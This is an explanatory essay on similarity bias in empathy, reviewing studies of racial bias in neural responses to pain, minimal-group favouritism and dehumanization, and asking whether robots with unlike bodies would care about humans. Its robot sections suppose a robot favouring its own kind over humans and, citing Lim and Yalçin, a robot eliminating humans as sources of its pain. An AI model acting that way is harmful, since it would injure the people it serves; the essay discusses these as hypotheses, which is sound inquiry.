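# Similarity bias in empathy, and whether robots with unlike bodies would care about humans

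## What empathy is, and why a robot's body might matter to it

Empathy is responding to another's state by feeling something like it or by understanding it. Similarity bias is the tendency to give more empathy or help to those who resemble oneself. Psychologists have long studied this bias in people. It may also matter for robots, because engineers want them to look after humans in places such as care homes and disaster zones, and their bodies have little in common with ours. If caring about someone depends on being built like them, a robot might care about us only weakly, or mostly about other robots.

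### One burnt hand

A cook burns his hand on a pan handle he didn't know was hot while a colleague watches. She can have several responses, and researchers have separate names for them, though they don't always agree on the names.

A woman who hears a cook yell may feel alarmed before she works out what went wrong. If his alarm spreads to her and she doesn't register that it started with him, this is emotional contagion. A baby in the next room who cries because the cook yelled is a purer case.

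Affective empathy is being moved by another's state, so that their distress is unpleasant to oneself. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, calls this "empathy" and gives it four components. For the colleague to empathize with the cook, she must be in an emotional state, it must resemble his, it must have arisen because she saw or imagined his, and she must know that he is the source of it. Contagion lacks this fourth component.

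Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else feels, whether or not it moves you. The colleague can work out that the pain will get worse before it gets better, and that the cook is embarrassed and would prefer no fuss. A torturer needs the same skill. Singer classes it as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and emotions to others.

Sympathy, or compassion, is concern for another's good that motivates help. The colleague feels sorry for the cook and wants his hand to stop hurting, even if her own hand doesn't tingle. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, a review of empathy in psychiatric conditions, describes sympathy as a frequent result of shared feeling but says it can also come from thinking through the other's perspective. This second route matters for robots because it might let a machine without skin become concerned about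 a person's burn.

Shared feeling does not always lead to helping. If the cook's pain overwhelms his colleague, she may leave the kitchen. Singer calls this empathic distress, in which the line between self and other blurs and the observer wants to escape the sufferer's pain. Similarly, a robot with something like affective empathy could in principle relieve its own discomfort by turning its camera away.

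Some researchers prefer one broad term for all of this. In *Empathy*, Preston and de Waal (2001) count as empathy any process in which attending to another's state produces a state in the observer that fits the other's situation better than the observer's own. They define it this broadly because they think one mechanism underlies all these processes. In their Perception-Action Model, attending to someone's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state, which prime the matching bodily responses unless something inhibits them. When the colleague sees skin touch hot metal, the patterns in her nervous system that represent burning become active, and her heart and muscles start to get ready. On this account, she understands the burn partly through the same processes that operate when she is burnt herself.

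Preston and de Waal hold that the more alike two individuals' representations are, the more easily one can process the other's state and respond well to it. A robot with a steel gripper and no pain sensors has, by default, no system for feeling burns that it could reuse to process a human's burn. A human likewise has little to reuse when looking at a robot with a failing battery. But their model describes animals with nervous systems, and whether anything like it would hold in a machine is an open question.

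### A brain signal, a rating and an act of help

Researchers who want to know how much the colleague empathises can look in three places, and the answers need not agree.

Researchers can record a neural response. Singer describes a set-up in which a volunteer in a brain scanner sometimes receives a painful stimulus to the hand and sometimes only learns that another person, outside the scanner, is receiving one. The researchers look for brain regions that become active in both cases. Overlap is evidence of shared processing, which is closest to affective empathy, but it doesn't show whether the volunteer would act to stop the other person's pain.

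Researchers can ask for a rating, but the wording affects what it measures. "How much does his hand hurt?" tests cognitive empathy, "how upset are you?" tests affective empathy, and "how sorry do you feel for him?" tests sympathy. People may also adjust their answers to look decent. Saying that one would help is still a rating, so *Testing the impact of interpersonal regulatory fit on empathy* treats empathy, the intention to help and actual helpful behaviour as different outcomes.

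Researchers can also watch for an act of help, preferably one that requires the helper to give something up. Preston and de Waal describe an experiment in which rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food. The experimenters then arranged for the chain that delivered more food to also shock another monkey in view. The measure is how much food a monkey gives up by avoiding that chain. Acts are harder to fake than ratings, but it is more difficult to tell what motivates them. The monkey may want the other's pain to stop, or it may want to be rid of an unpleasant sight.

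The three look different in machines. An engineer can read a simulated agent's internal variables directly, which no scanner allows, but a variable labelled "distress" may or may not represent distress. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, can write that it is sorry about the burn, but writing this is closer to giving a rating than to helping by bringing a bowl of cold water.

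### Four things that may steer empathy

The strength of empathy may depend on bodily likeness, but it may also depend on three other factors. One is familiarity, which means having lived or dealt with an individual or its type. Another is group membership, which means seeing the other as "one of us" (the in-group) rather than as an outsider (the out-group). The third is mutual dependence, where each needs the other to get by.

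Suppose a shepherd has worked with the same sheepdog for ten years. One morning the dog and a hiker she has never met both burn themselves on her stove. If bodily likeness guides her empathy, she should feel more for the hiker, who has hands, bare skin and a face like hers. Three other factors favour the dog, because she knows it well, it belongs to her household, and they depend on each other, she for moving the flock and it for food.

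Small changes to the story separate those three. If she sells the dog to a neighbour, the dependence ends but the familiarity remains. A new dog that arrived yesterday brings dependence with almost no familiarity. If the hiker mentions that he grew up in her village, he becomes one of her own people, though his body hasn't changed, she has still known him for only five minutes, and she still doesn't need him. These factors are hardest for a researcher to separate in kin. A sister usually looks like you, grew up with you, belongs to your group and relies on you, so a researcher who sees a strong response to her pain can tell very little about which of these produced it.

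Preston and de Waal define two of the four separately. Familiarity is previous experience with the individual, and similarity is perceived overlap in such things as species, personality, age or gender, so it covers much more than bodily likeness. *Similarity versus familiarity* (2002), a published commentary, objected that their explanation still conflates the two, and that separating them might reveal two kinds of empathy, one egocentric and one "empathy proper". In their model, dependence works by making one individual pay attention to the other, whether it is brief, as when two strangers have to cooperate on a task, or lifelong, as between spouses.

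The minimal group method lets experimenters study the effect of group membership alone, using groups with nothing else attached to them. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe the original version, which the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran with participants aged 14 and 15. Participants guessed the number of dots on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each participant privately which group he or she was in, supposedly based on these answers, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each participant next divided money between pairs of other people, knowing only each person's code number and group. Nobody could award money to themselves. As Tajfel and Turner (1979) point out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, the groups had no contact, no old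 quarrel and no conflict of interest. The choices separated wanting more money for one's own group from wanting to be ahead of the other group. To use invented figures, a participant might choose between 12 coins for each side, and 9 for the in-group against 4 for the out-group. The second option gives the in-group three fewer coins but puts it five coins ahead. Psychologists call favouring one's own group under these conditions the minimal group effect.

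The original version did not separate group membership from similarity, because someone who thought she was in the Klee group also thought that its members shared her taste. In *Social categorization and similarity in intergroup behaviour*, Billig and Tajfel (1973) fixed this by telling participants that they had been grouped by chance alone. They compared this with a condition in which participants did resemble one another but the experimenters never mentioned groups. Mentioning groups may still hint that the experimenter expects favouritism, and this is harder to rule out. Tajfel and Turner answered that nobody can test the effect of a group label without using one. These experiments measure favouritism with money, and nobody in them is in pain, so a researcher interested in empathy has to apply the labels to people who are suffering.

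### The worry about robots

The worry, which participants in an online exchange posed for AI, goes roughly like this:

1. Human empathy weakens as the other's body becomes less like one's own.
2. Robots will differ from humans in body and in what can harm them.
3. A robot's empathy would work as human empathy does.
4. So a robot would favour its own kind over humans.

The conclusion assumes that robots are alike, but a warehouse arm, a delivery drone and a walking humanoid may have as little in common with one another as with a person. It also ranks only whom a robot would care about more, which doesn't show that it would care little about humans. A parent who would save her own child first may still run into the road for a stranger's. The effect on humans also depends on which kind of empathy weakens. A robot with little affective empathy for humans but good cognitive empathy would understand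 our feelings well but not be troubled by our pain. Singer gives psychopathy as the human example of that combination.

Testing the claim about human empathy requires experiments that vary the body and keep everything else the same. Comparing people's feelings for dogs and lobsters isn't enough, because the two animals differ both in body and in how long they have lived in people's homes. Animals raised away from their own strain provide a better test, because the experimenter can separate the effects of looks and genes from those of upbringing.

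Robots will clearly have different bodies from ours, but it is less clear whether they will differ in vulnerability. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a chapter on empathy in robots, Lim and Yalçin (2026) liken a low battery to hunger and hot motors to an overheated body. But they also note that robots can build on one another's learning from saved checkpoints. If what a machine has learnt survives in a copy, the loss of its body may not be much like a death. To judge how vulnerable a given robot is, it would help to know what it can sense about its own condition, what stops it working, and what a repair or a backup restores.

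The argument depends mostly on the premise that a robot's empathy would work as ours does, and no experiment on humans or animals can settle whether that is true. The relevant test would give an artificial agent partners with like and unlike bodies and record which ones it helps, without anyone having trained it to prefer its own kind. Engineers might also make the premise true by copying the human pattern on purpose. *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, a review of empathy design for social robots, lists similarity, familiarity and social bonds as influences on human empathy, and suggests that robots may also behave differently towards people according to their relationship.

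### The case for shared fragility

An opposing argument starts from the same bodies and ends somewhere more hopeful:

1. Any agent with a body can suffer damage, run short of energy and break down.
2. An agent that has to prevent this will come to value its own upkeep.
3. Such an agent can recognise the same need in others, and will often rely on them to meet its own.
4. So embodied agents of many kinds would converge on similar values, among them care for one another.

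*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defends a version of this. It treats an agent's self as including whatever the agent can reliably control. If helping others extends that control, they can become part of the agent's self, and the agent then cares about them. The underlying design idea is homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables such as temperature or energy within the range needed to keep functioning. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) credits Man and Damasio with the related proposal that a machine that must keep its body within such limits gains a kind of vulnerability and might come to show empathy.

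The weak step is the move from valuing one's own upkeep to valuing everyone's. Two thirsty people with one cup of water have the same values in one sense, and may fight for that very reason. Lim and Yalçin raise the possibility that a robot with a drive to reduce its own pain might try to eliminate the sources of that pain, including humans. The 2025 argument is also ambiguous, because it expands the self to include "other similarly embodied agents". Humans qualify if "similarly" means only that the other agent can break, but if it means having the same sort of body, robots with unlike bodies may still not care about humans.

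Evidence for the hopeful view would come from unlike beings that depend on each other, and from artificial agents with bodily needs. If such agents help partners they could safely ignore, and nobody built in a reason to help, that would support convergence. If they look after only themselves, shared fragility is not enough to make them care about others.

### Care as a product of design and training

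On a third view, both arguments overstate the body's importance. An artificial agent pursues whatever its design and training have made matter to it, whether or not its makers intended that. A robot's motors or skin therefore don't determine whose condition it will care about.

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) choose whether a simulated agent only observes its partner's internal state or has its own state directly coupled to it. Lim and Yalçin describe a physical robot, Leonardo, which Cynthia Breazeal's group taught, in the sort of voice adults use with infants, that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good. Leonardo learned which toy was good from its teachers, not from its build, and they could presumably have taught it the reverse.

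This view doesn't guarantee that robots will care about humans, since training can miss its target and a designer may choose a bad target. The worry about unlike bodies assumes that robots would favour their own kind, and a system that learns from human behaviour could pick up that habit from humans. The most direct test of the view would be to change the training while keeping the body, then change the body while keeping the training, and see which change affects whom the agent helps.

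## Watching a needle enter another person's hand: race, group and responses to pain

The worry about robots starts from the claim that people feel less for bodies unlike their own. Neuroscientists have tested a small part of this claim by showing people videos of a needle going into skin that is either the same colour as theirs or a different one, and recording their brain and bodily responses. Any difference in response is hard to attribute to appearance alone, because a person of another race may also be less familiar, may count as an outsider, and may belong to a group that the viewer has learnt to dislike.

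### The needle and the cotton swab

In *Their pain is not Our pain* (2012), Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues showed 27 people in Italy 360 clips each while scanning their brains. Each clip lasted about three seconds and began with a right hand, seen from the angle at which people see their own, and a needle or cotton swab just above it. After a second, the needle sank deep into the hand or the swab touched it in the same place. The hand never moved and the person holding the syringe was out of sight, so viewers had no flinch or grimace to react to.

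The studies include swab clips because a viewer might react to a hand for reasons unrelated to pain. She might stare longer at an unfamiliar one, for instance. For each type of hand, the researchers subtract the response to the swab from the response to the needle and treat the remainder as the response to pain. They then compare the remainders. To use invented figures, suppose a brain region's activity is 10 for the needle and 4 for the swab when the hand is of the viewer's own race, and 8 and 5 when it is of another race. The responses to pain are then 6 and 3. Of that 3-point gap, 2 points come from a weaker reaction to the needle and 1 comes from a stronger reaction to the swab. It would be odd to call that stronger reaction a lack of empathy. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to come partly from the swab clips.

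The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity. Researchers mostly look at two regions that are active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. The anterior insula helps to represent the state of one's own body, and the anterior cingulate cortex is more involved in preparing to respond.

Other researchers measure how easily the brain can make a hand muscle move. They apply a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand and record how much the muscle twitches. Avenanti (2010) reports that the twitch shrinks when people watch a needle enter the same muscle in someone else, and that the reduction correlates with how they rate the sensory side of that person's pain. Pupil size and skin conductance, which rises with sweat, are cruder measures of arousal.

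These signals come closest to affective empathy, and they can vary while cognitive empathy stays the same. Azevedo's viewers rated the pain as equally strong whatever the colour of the hand, but their brain and pupil responses differed.

Xu and colleagues had published an early version of the experiment in 2009, using faces instead of hands. *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues, 2013) describes how Caucasian and Chinese viewers watched Caucasian and Chinese actors keep a neutral expression while a needle or a cotton bud touched their cheeks. The viewers' anterior cingulate and left insula responded less to the pain of people of the other race. The samples were small, with 17 and 16 viewers according to *The functional brain networks of intergroup empathy bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025).

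### The violet hand

Viewers in Xu's study may have responded less because the faces were of an unfamiliar kind or because they had learnt to think badly of the group, and the result can't show which. To separate these explanations, researchers in Italy coloured some of the hands violet. A violet hand is stranger than any human hand a viewer has seen, but viewers haven't learnt stereotypes about violet people. They should therefore respond more to violet hands than to hands of another race if prejudice weakens the response to pain, and less if strangeness does.

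*Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain* (Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti, 2010) reports a result that points to prejudice. Black and white viewers had smaller muscle twitches when they watched a needle enter a hand of their own race or a violet hand, but not when it entered a hand of the other race. This deficit was larger in viewers with a stronger implicit racial bias, which researchers measure by timing how quickly people pair faces of each race with good and bad words. According to National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else’s pain*, the needle increased viewers' skin conductance for every hand, but the increase came later for hands of the other race.

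Avenanti took this to mean that people empathise with strangers by default and that racial bias can suppress the response. Live Science's *I Feel Your Pain, Unless You're From a Different Race* went further and called the missing empathy "learned and not innate". The experiment shows that an odd skin colour alone doesn't eliminate the motor response, and that people with more implicit bias have a larger racial gap. It doesn't show when or how the bias or the gap developed, so it doesn't quite establish that the missing empathy is learned.

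Azevedo and colleagues, who included Avenanti and Aglioti, then showed violet hands to 14 white Italians and 13 Black Africans living in Italy as they lay in a scanner. The violet hands were recoloured hands of the other race, so a white viewer saw a Black person's hand turned violet, with its shape unchanged. Viewers rated these hands as the least familiar, and about as unlike their own as other-race hands. This time the violet hands drew a much weaker response.

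| Response to pain | Own-race hand | Other-race hand | Violet hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in muscle twitch (Avenanti and colleagues) | present | absent | present |
| Left anterior insula (Azevedo and colleagues) | stronger | weaker | weaker |
| Cingulate cortex (Azevedo and colleagues) | stronger | stronger | weaker |
| Pupil widening (Azevedo and colleagues) | largest | smaller | smallest |

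The pupil and cingulate results fit the idea that strangeness matters. The insula result is harder to interpret, because the insula responded about equally to violet and other-race hands. But Azevedo and colleagues also found evidence that prejudice matters. The more implicit bias viewers had, the larger the gap between their left insula's responses to own-race and other-race pain (a correlation of 0.58), and implicit bias still predicted that gap after the researchers accounted for how familiar and how similar the hands seemed. They conclude that both strangeness and prejudice affect the response. On this reading, viewers respond less to members of a known group because of what they have learnt about it, and respond weakly to an unknown group because it is unfamiliar.

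The two experiments gave similar results for hands of another race but conflicting results for violet ones, perhaps partly because they measured different things. The twitch seems to follow the sensory side of pain, such as where the needle goes in, whereas the insula and the pupils have more to do with how the viewer feels about it. Someone might register exactly which muscle the needle enters in a violet hand and still not be much moved. That would reconcile the violet results, but it doesn't explain why the sensory and motor regions in Azevedo's scans responded similarly to all the hands, without the racial gap that Avenanti had found with the magnetic pulse. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that the pulse may pick up weak effects that a scanner misses.

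There is also reason to doubt that Azevedo's violet result reflects bodily difference. Viewers may have found a violet hand implausible, and people who suspect a hand is a prop have less reason to be upset when a needle goes into it. Azevedo and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The racial gap in the insula is probably smaller than it looks, because they chose a spot in the left insula that had responded more to own-race pain than to the other two kinds combined, and then compared the hands at that spot using the same data. When they compared own-race with other-race pain directly across the whole brain, no region passed their threshold. The pupil result doesn't depend on choosing a spot, so I'd give it more weight than the insula result.

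Avenanti's result suggests that people can still respond fully to an odd-looking body if they haven't learnt to dislike its owner, while Azevedo's suggests that unfamiliarity weakens the response even without dislike. Likeness may matter too, since Riečanský, Lengersdorff and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing self-other bodily overlap increases sensorimotor resonance to others’ pain*, link the response to how far another's body seems to overlap with one's own. However, neither violet-hand experiment tested a body as different from ours as a steel gripper, since a violet hand still has human skin and five fingers.

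### Teams with no history

Another way to separate race from group membership is to put people of different races on the same team. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues did this with 20 white Australians. Each filled in a questionnaire about moral and authoritarian attitudes and was told that the researchers would group people with similar beliefs, but the researchers assigned the teams at random. Participants therefore had a reason to think their teammates were like them, which Billig and Tajfel had taken care to remove. Each team included two white and two Chinese actors. Participants practised until they could reliably say who was on which team, then watched the needle and the cotton bud touch the actors' cheeks.

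Outside the scanner, participants' responses depended on team but not on race. They identified with their own team and also favoured teammates in a word-sorting task that tests automatic associations with faces. Inside the scanner, the cingulate, the insula and sensory areas responded more to the pain of white actors, and the actors' team made no significant difference. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues suggest that race drives an early, automatic response. A more mundane explanation is that an actor's race is visible in every clip, while a viewer has to remember the team. A sample of 20 could also easily miss a small effect of team.

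Shen, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried again with 29 Chinese students in *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*. They put each student on a red or a green team that had both Chinese and Western members. They looked only at brain regions already linked to pain, which makes small effects easier to detect. The cingulate responded more to Chinese faces than to Western ones, and the right insula responded more to teammates than to members of the other team.

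This looks like the team effect that the Australian experiment missed, but it may not be specific to pain. The right insula also responded more to teammates when a swab touched them, so the students may simply have paid more attention to their own team. The results also don't establish the title's claim that sharing a team reduces racial bias. If it did, the gap between Chinese and Western faces should have been smaller among teammates, and Shen and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and team. They rely instead on correlations between activity in the insula and in the cingulate, which can't show that the team label changed the response to race.

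In their data, students with more implicit bias had a larger racial gap in cingulate response during the needle clips (a correlation of 0.46) but a smaller one during the swab clips (−0.47). Subtracting the swab response from the needle response would therefore make the link with implicit bias look stronger than it was for the needle alone.

There is some better evidence that team labels have an effect. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues describe an experiment that recorded scalp electrical activity in Chinese viewers as they looked at faces in pain. Early signals showed a racial bias, which disappeared for faces on the viewer's own mixed-race team but remained for faces on the other team. So a team label can probably change how people process a face, but it is unclear whether it changes how much they are moved by watching a needle enter someone's hand.

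### What the pooled studies add

Each experiment is small, so it helps to combine them. Sun and colleagues pooled 19 imaging studies, of which 14 compared races and five compared other kinds of group. Responses that were stronger to the in-group's suffering clustered in the left insula and in the middle of the frontal lobe. This suggests that the individual findings aren't just noise. *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy* (2018), a review, also describes the evidence for a racial effect as consistent. But Sun and colleagues' method looks for overlap among the locations that studies report, and a study that finds no difference has no location to contribute. The result is therefore weak evidence of how large the bias is or how often it fails to appear.

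Saarinen, Keltikangas-Järvinen and Ravaja, in *Ethnicity, minority status, and inter-group bias* (2023), pooled 50 datasets with 1,211 people to test whether minorities and majorities show the same bias in their responses to faces in general, not only to pain. Members of ethnic majorities responded differently to majority and minority faces, but members of minorities showed no significant difference. Bodily likeness alone does not easily explain this result. If a white person's face looks unlike a Black person's, the reverse is equally true, so likeness should bias both groups.

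However, the minority result rests on only 11 datasets and 246 people, most of them recent immigrants. It also fits poorly with the needle experiments. Azevedo's 13 Black viewers were a minority in Italy, and their left insula also responded more to the pain of their own race. The bias may differ between looking at a face and watching someone get hurt, or there may be too little pooled data to detect it.

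Experiments that ask people whether they see pain have much larger samples. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* combines 40 of them, with 6,252 participants in total. Both Black and white viewers saw pain less readily on Black faces than on white ones. Seeing pain in a face is cognitive empathy, so these experiments don't measure the same thing as the scanner study. Black viewers look more like the Black people pictured and belong to the same racial group, so neither likeness nor group membership predicts their bias. Stereotypes that Black and white people both pick up from society could explain it. Viewers who dehumanized Black people more, or had less contact with them, showed more bias, but these associations were small.

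### From a brain signal to an act of help

Even a reliable difference in the insula would not show that people care less. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) pooled 50 imaging studies of empathy and other ways of thinking about people. The anterior insula responded more to the viewer's in-group in some comparisons and more to an out-group in others. In tasks about empathy across races, the right anterior insula responded more to people of the viewer's own race, but across all tasks about race, it responded more to people of another race. The region is also involved in attention to whatever stands out, so its activity alone doesn't show whether the viewer is feeling someone's pain or has just noticed something unusual.

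A researcher could settle this by giving viewers a chance to help. Azevedo's viewers, like those of Contreras-Huerta and Shen, only watched the clips and rated the pain. The closest test is an experiment with football fans described by Contreras-Huerta and colleagues. The left insula responded more when a fan of the viewer's own team was in pain than when a rival was, and this difference was associated with more frequent helping. But Sun and colleagues list only 16 viewers for the experiment, all men, and a rival fan is an opponent as well as an outsider. Another experiment linked a racial difference in the medial prefrontal cortex's response to greater altruistic motivation towards the viewer's own race, but that doesn't show that viewers would give anything up to help.

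The link from empathy to treatment is firmer in the 40 experiments on seeing pain. Participants who saw less pain on Black faces also tended to favour less treatment for it. Their bias in treatment could begin with a failure to notice pain, so someone who would willingly relieve any pain she noticed might still leave a Black patient without relief.

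## Denying mind and feeling to other people

Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than human, often by denying them thought or feeling. It goes further than missing the pain in a patient's face, because someone who misses it still sees the patient as a person who could be in pain. If humans dehumanize one another despite having similar bodies, then a similar body can't be enough to make anyone care. But researchers disagree about how to measure dehumanization and whether it causes cruelty.

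### Photographs of homeless people

People may hide contempt on questionnaires, so Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, looked for it with a brain scanner. They drew on a theory that people judge a social group by whether it means well (warmth) and whether it can act on its intentions (competence). Americans tend to see the middle class as both warm and competent, and feel pride. They tend to envy the rich, whom they see as competent but cold, and pity the elderly, whom they see as warm but incompetent. They tend to see homeless people and drug addicts as neither warm nor competent, and feel disgust.

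In a study by Harris and Fiske, ten Princeton undergraduates looked at 48 photographs of people from different social groups for six seconds each, and after each one chose the emotion it had made them feel. The study focused mainly on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is more active when people think about people than when they think about things. It responded to photographs of groups that people feel proud of, envy or pity. Photographs of homeless people and drug addicts produced no response there above the researchers' threshold, but they did activate the insula and the amygdala, which Harris and Fiske took as a sign of disgust. Another 12 students looked at pictures of objects. Vomit and an overflowing toilet didn't engage the prefrontal region either. Only enviable objects, such as a stack of money, engaged it, and students said they envied the owner, not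 the money.

This doesn't show that the students saw homeless people as things. Harris and Fiske also measured the patch of cortex that the other three kinds of photograph had activated, and the photographs of homeless people and addicts activated it too, but more weakly. The peak t value, which indicates how clearly a response stands out from noise, was 2.79, against 3.55 to 4.27 for the other groups. With ten participants, 2.79 misses the 1% threshold they used but would pass the more common 5% one. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because they had picked the patch for its response to the other photographs. But Harris and Fiske found the weaker response again in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, so it probably wasn't a fluke.

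The study measures something close to the first step of cognitive empathy, which is to start thinking about what is going on in someone's head. It doesn't measure affective empathy, because nobody in the photographs was being hurt. A passer-by who doesn't take that first step won't work out that the man in the doorway is cold. Outsider status alone doesn't prevent people from taking it. In earlier work, Fiske's group found that the region responded when white participants looked at Black faces, even though white viewers in some of the needle experiments responded less to the pain of people of other races.

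### The "Ascent of Man" slider

Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, suspected that many people would openly call other groups less human if asked. They used the familiar drawing of human evolution, in which five silhouettes lead from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. Participants moved a slider under the drawing to show how "evolved" they considered the average member of each group, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100. The instructions mentioned that some people seem no different from lower animals, which might have encouraged low scores. But 96 other Americans who used the slider without any instructions gave Americans 91 and Muslims 78, almost the same scores as participants who had read the instructions.

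In the first study, 172 Americans rated 13 groups. They rated Europeans and Japanese people about the same as Americans, and South Koreans, Chinese people and Mexican immigrants lower. Arabs scored 10.6 points below Americans, and Muslims 14.0 points below. Physical resemblance explains this order poorly. Most of the raters were white, but they rated Japanese people about the same as Americans. They rated South Koreans lower, although South Koreans and Japanese people differ little in build or colouring.

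The gaps were larger in some of the later studies, but the averages hide a lot of disagreement among the raters.

| Raters and the group they rated | Average gap below own group | Gap given by the middle rater | Gap that the top quarter reached or exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans rating Arabs | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Americans rating Arabs, after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
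| Britons rating Muslims, after two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Hungarians rating the Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Americans rating the extremist group ISIS | 37.0 | 29 | 71.8 |

The typical American in these samples rated Arabs as just as evolved as Americans, and the gap in average ratings came from a minority who rated Arabs far lower. By contrast, more than half of the Hungarians rated the Roma well below themselves.

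Americans who placed Arabs further below Americans on the slider wanted the United States to issue Arabs a smaller share of visas. They also felt less sympathy for an Arab teenager in a story in which police took him away for shoplifting but sent his white friend home. In one study, participants could keep a dollar or give part of it to civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen, and those with larger gaps between their ratings of the two groups gave less. That result deserves more attention than the ratings because giving cost the participants real money. But the correlation was weak, at −0.24, and the slider's contribution was only borderline significant once Kteily and colleagues accounted for general prejudice against Arabs.

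A stronger link appeared shortly after the Boston bombings. Participants who rated Arabs further below Americans agreed more with a message that called for wiping every Muslim off the planet (a correlation of 0.53), though average agreement was only 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average gap between the ratings of Americans and Arabs was 10.8 points two months before the attack, rose just after it, and was back to 10.1 six months after. Kteily and colleagues call the rise a spike in dehumanization, but it came more from higher scores for Americans than from lower scores for Arabs, so some of it may have been solidarity with the victims.

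The weaker side in a conflict can give dehumanizing ratings too. When Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza, each side dehumanized the other to an extreme and similar degree.

People treat how human a group is and how much they dislike it as separate questions. Slider ratings still predicted many of the outcomes after Kteily and colleagues accounted for how coldly participants felt towards the group. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) also scanned people as they rated ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, and found that rating a group's humanity engaged the brain differently from rating how much they disliked it. These results don't show whether someone who gives Muslims 60 really doubts that they are human, or knows that they are and wants to insult them.

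### Like an animal or like a machine

The slider runs from ape to human, but people also call each other robots. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two ways of denying someone's humanity: likening them to animals and likening them to machines. As Kteily and colleagues describe it, the first denies people traits that set humans apart from other animals, such as reasoning, refinement and civility. The second denies them warmth and emotion, which are basic to humans even though other animals may have them too.

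Researchers usually measure both forms indirectly, by asking people how well a list of traits describes each group. In one study that Kteily and colleagues cite, Italians denied Haitians the traits that separate humans from animals, and denied Japanese people the traits that separate humans from machines. In each case, the denial predicted less willingness to help earthquake victims from that country. In another, Anglo-Australians rated ethnic Chinese people as lacking warmth and emotion but rated them above their own group on reasoning and refinement.

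These examples suggest that people deny different things to different groups, but the trait lists measure this unreliably. Kteily and colleagues had the same 57 Americans rate Arabs on them twice, four months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.02 for animal-like denial and 0.24 for machine-like denial, compared with 0.60 for the slider. A person's first score for animal-like denial was therefore almost no help in predicting their second. The lists also did not separate the two forms of denial well. In another sample, where the lists shared no traits, people who denied Arabs the traits on one list tended to deny them those on the other too (a correlation of 0.73).

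### Capacity to feel and capacity to act

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found a similar division in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a more general study of how people perceive minds. They collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, several adults, a frog, a family dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered either one mental capacity (for example, whether a five-year-old girl is more able to feel pain than a chimpanzee) or one personal judgement (for example, which character the respondent liked more).

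The researchers then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters. Eleven of them, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a dimension that Gray and colleagues call experience. The other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, formed a second dimension, which they call agency. Respondents thought God had a lot of agency but little experience. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, so one could reasonably question whether agency should be a separate dimension.

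The best reason to distinguish experience from agency is that they relate differently to moral judgements. Respondents said it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (a correlation of 0.85), while agency was much more weakly correlated with this judgement (0.26). If two characters had each caused a death, respondents thought the one with more agency deserved more punishment (0.82), and the correlation with experience was much weaker (0.22).

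People can grant someone experience while denying her agency, or the reverse. For example, the carer of a retired judge who has had a stroke knows that lifting her hurts and does it gently, but he also picks her clothes, sets her bedtime and discusses her with visitors as if she weren't in the room. He recognises her experience but wrongly denies her agency. A man she sent to prison 20 years ago makes the opposite mistake, remembering her as someone who calculated his sentence exactly and felt nothing as she read it out. If the survey is a guide, the carer would hate to hurt her but wouldn't blame her for much, while the former prisoner would blame her for a great deal and might not mind if she were hurt. The survey included a more extreme case of the carer's view, a man in a persistent vegetative state. Respondents gave him some experience and very little agency, according to Macmillan's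 *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a textbook figure based on the survey data.

Haslam's two forms of dehumanization, likening people to animals and likening them to machines, may not correspond exactly to denying agency and denying experience. If calling people animals denied only their agency, most of our reluctance to hurt them should remain, since animals can feel pain. But people poison rats without much regret, and someone who calls his neighbours rats probably doesn't mean that they lack agency. The comparison also brings in disgust and a sense of threat, which makes it hard to establish what dehumanization does.

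### Whether dehumanization causes cruelty

In the traditional account, people have a moral inhibition against harming other humans, and dehumanization weakens it. Perpetrators can then do what they wanted to do anyway, without guilt.

Philosophers including Kate Manne object that a lot of cruelty doesn't fit this account. Failing to see someone as human should make a perpetrator indifferent to that person's suffering, but many perpetrators want their victims to suffer. They humiliate their victims, put them through show trials and tell them why they deserve it, which would be pointless if the victims couldn't understand. Manne's example is the man who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He said he was punishing women for ignoring him and choosing other men. He could resent this only because he saw women as people who think, feel and choose.

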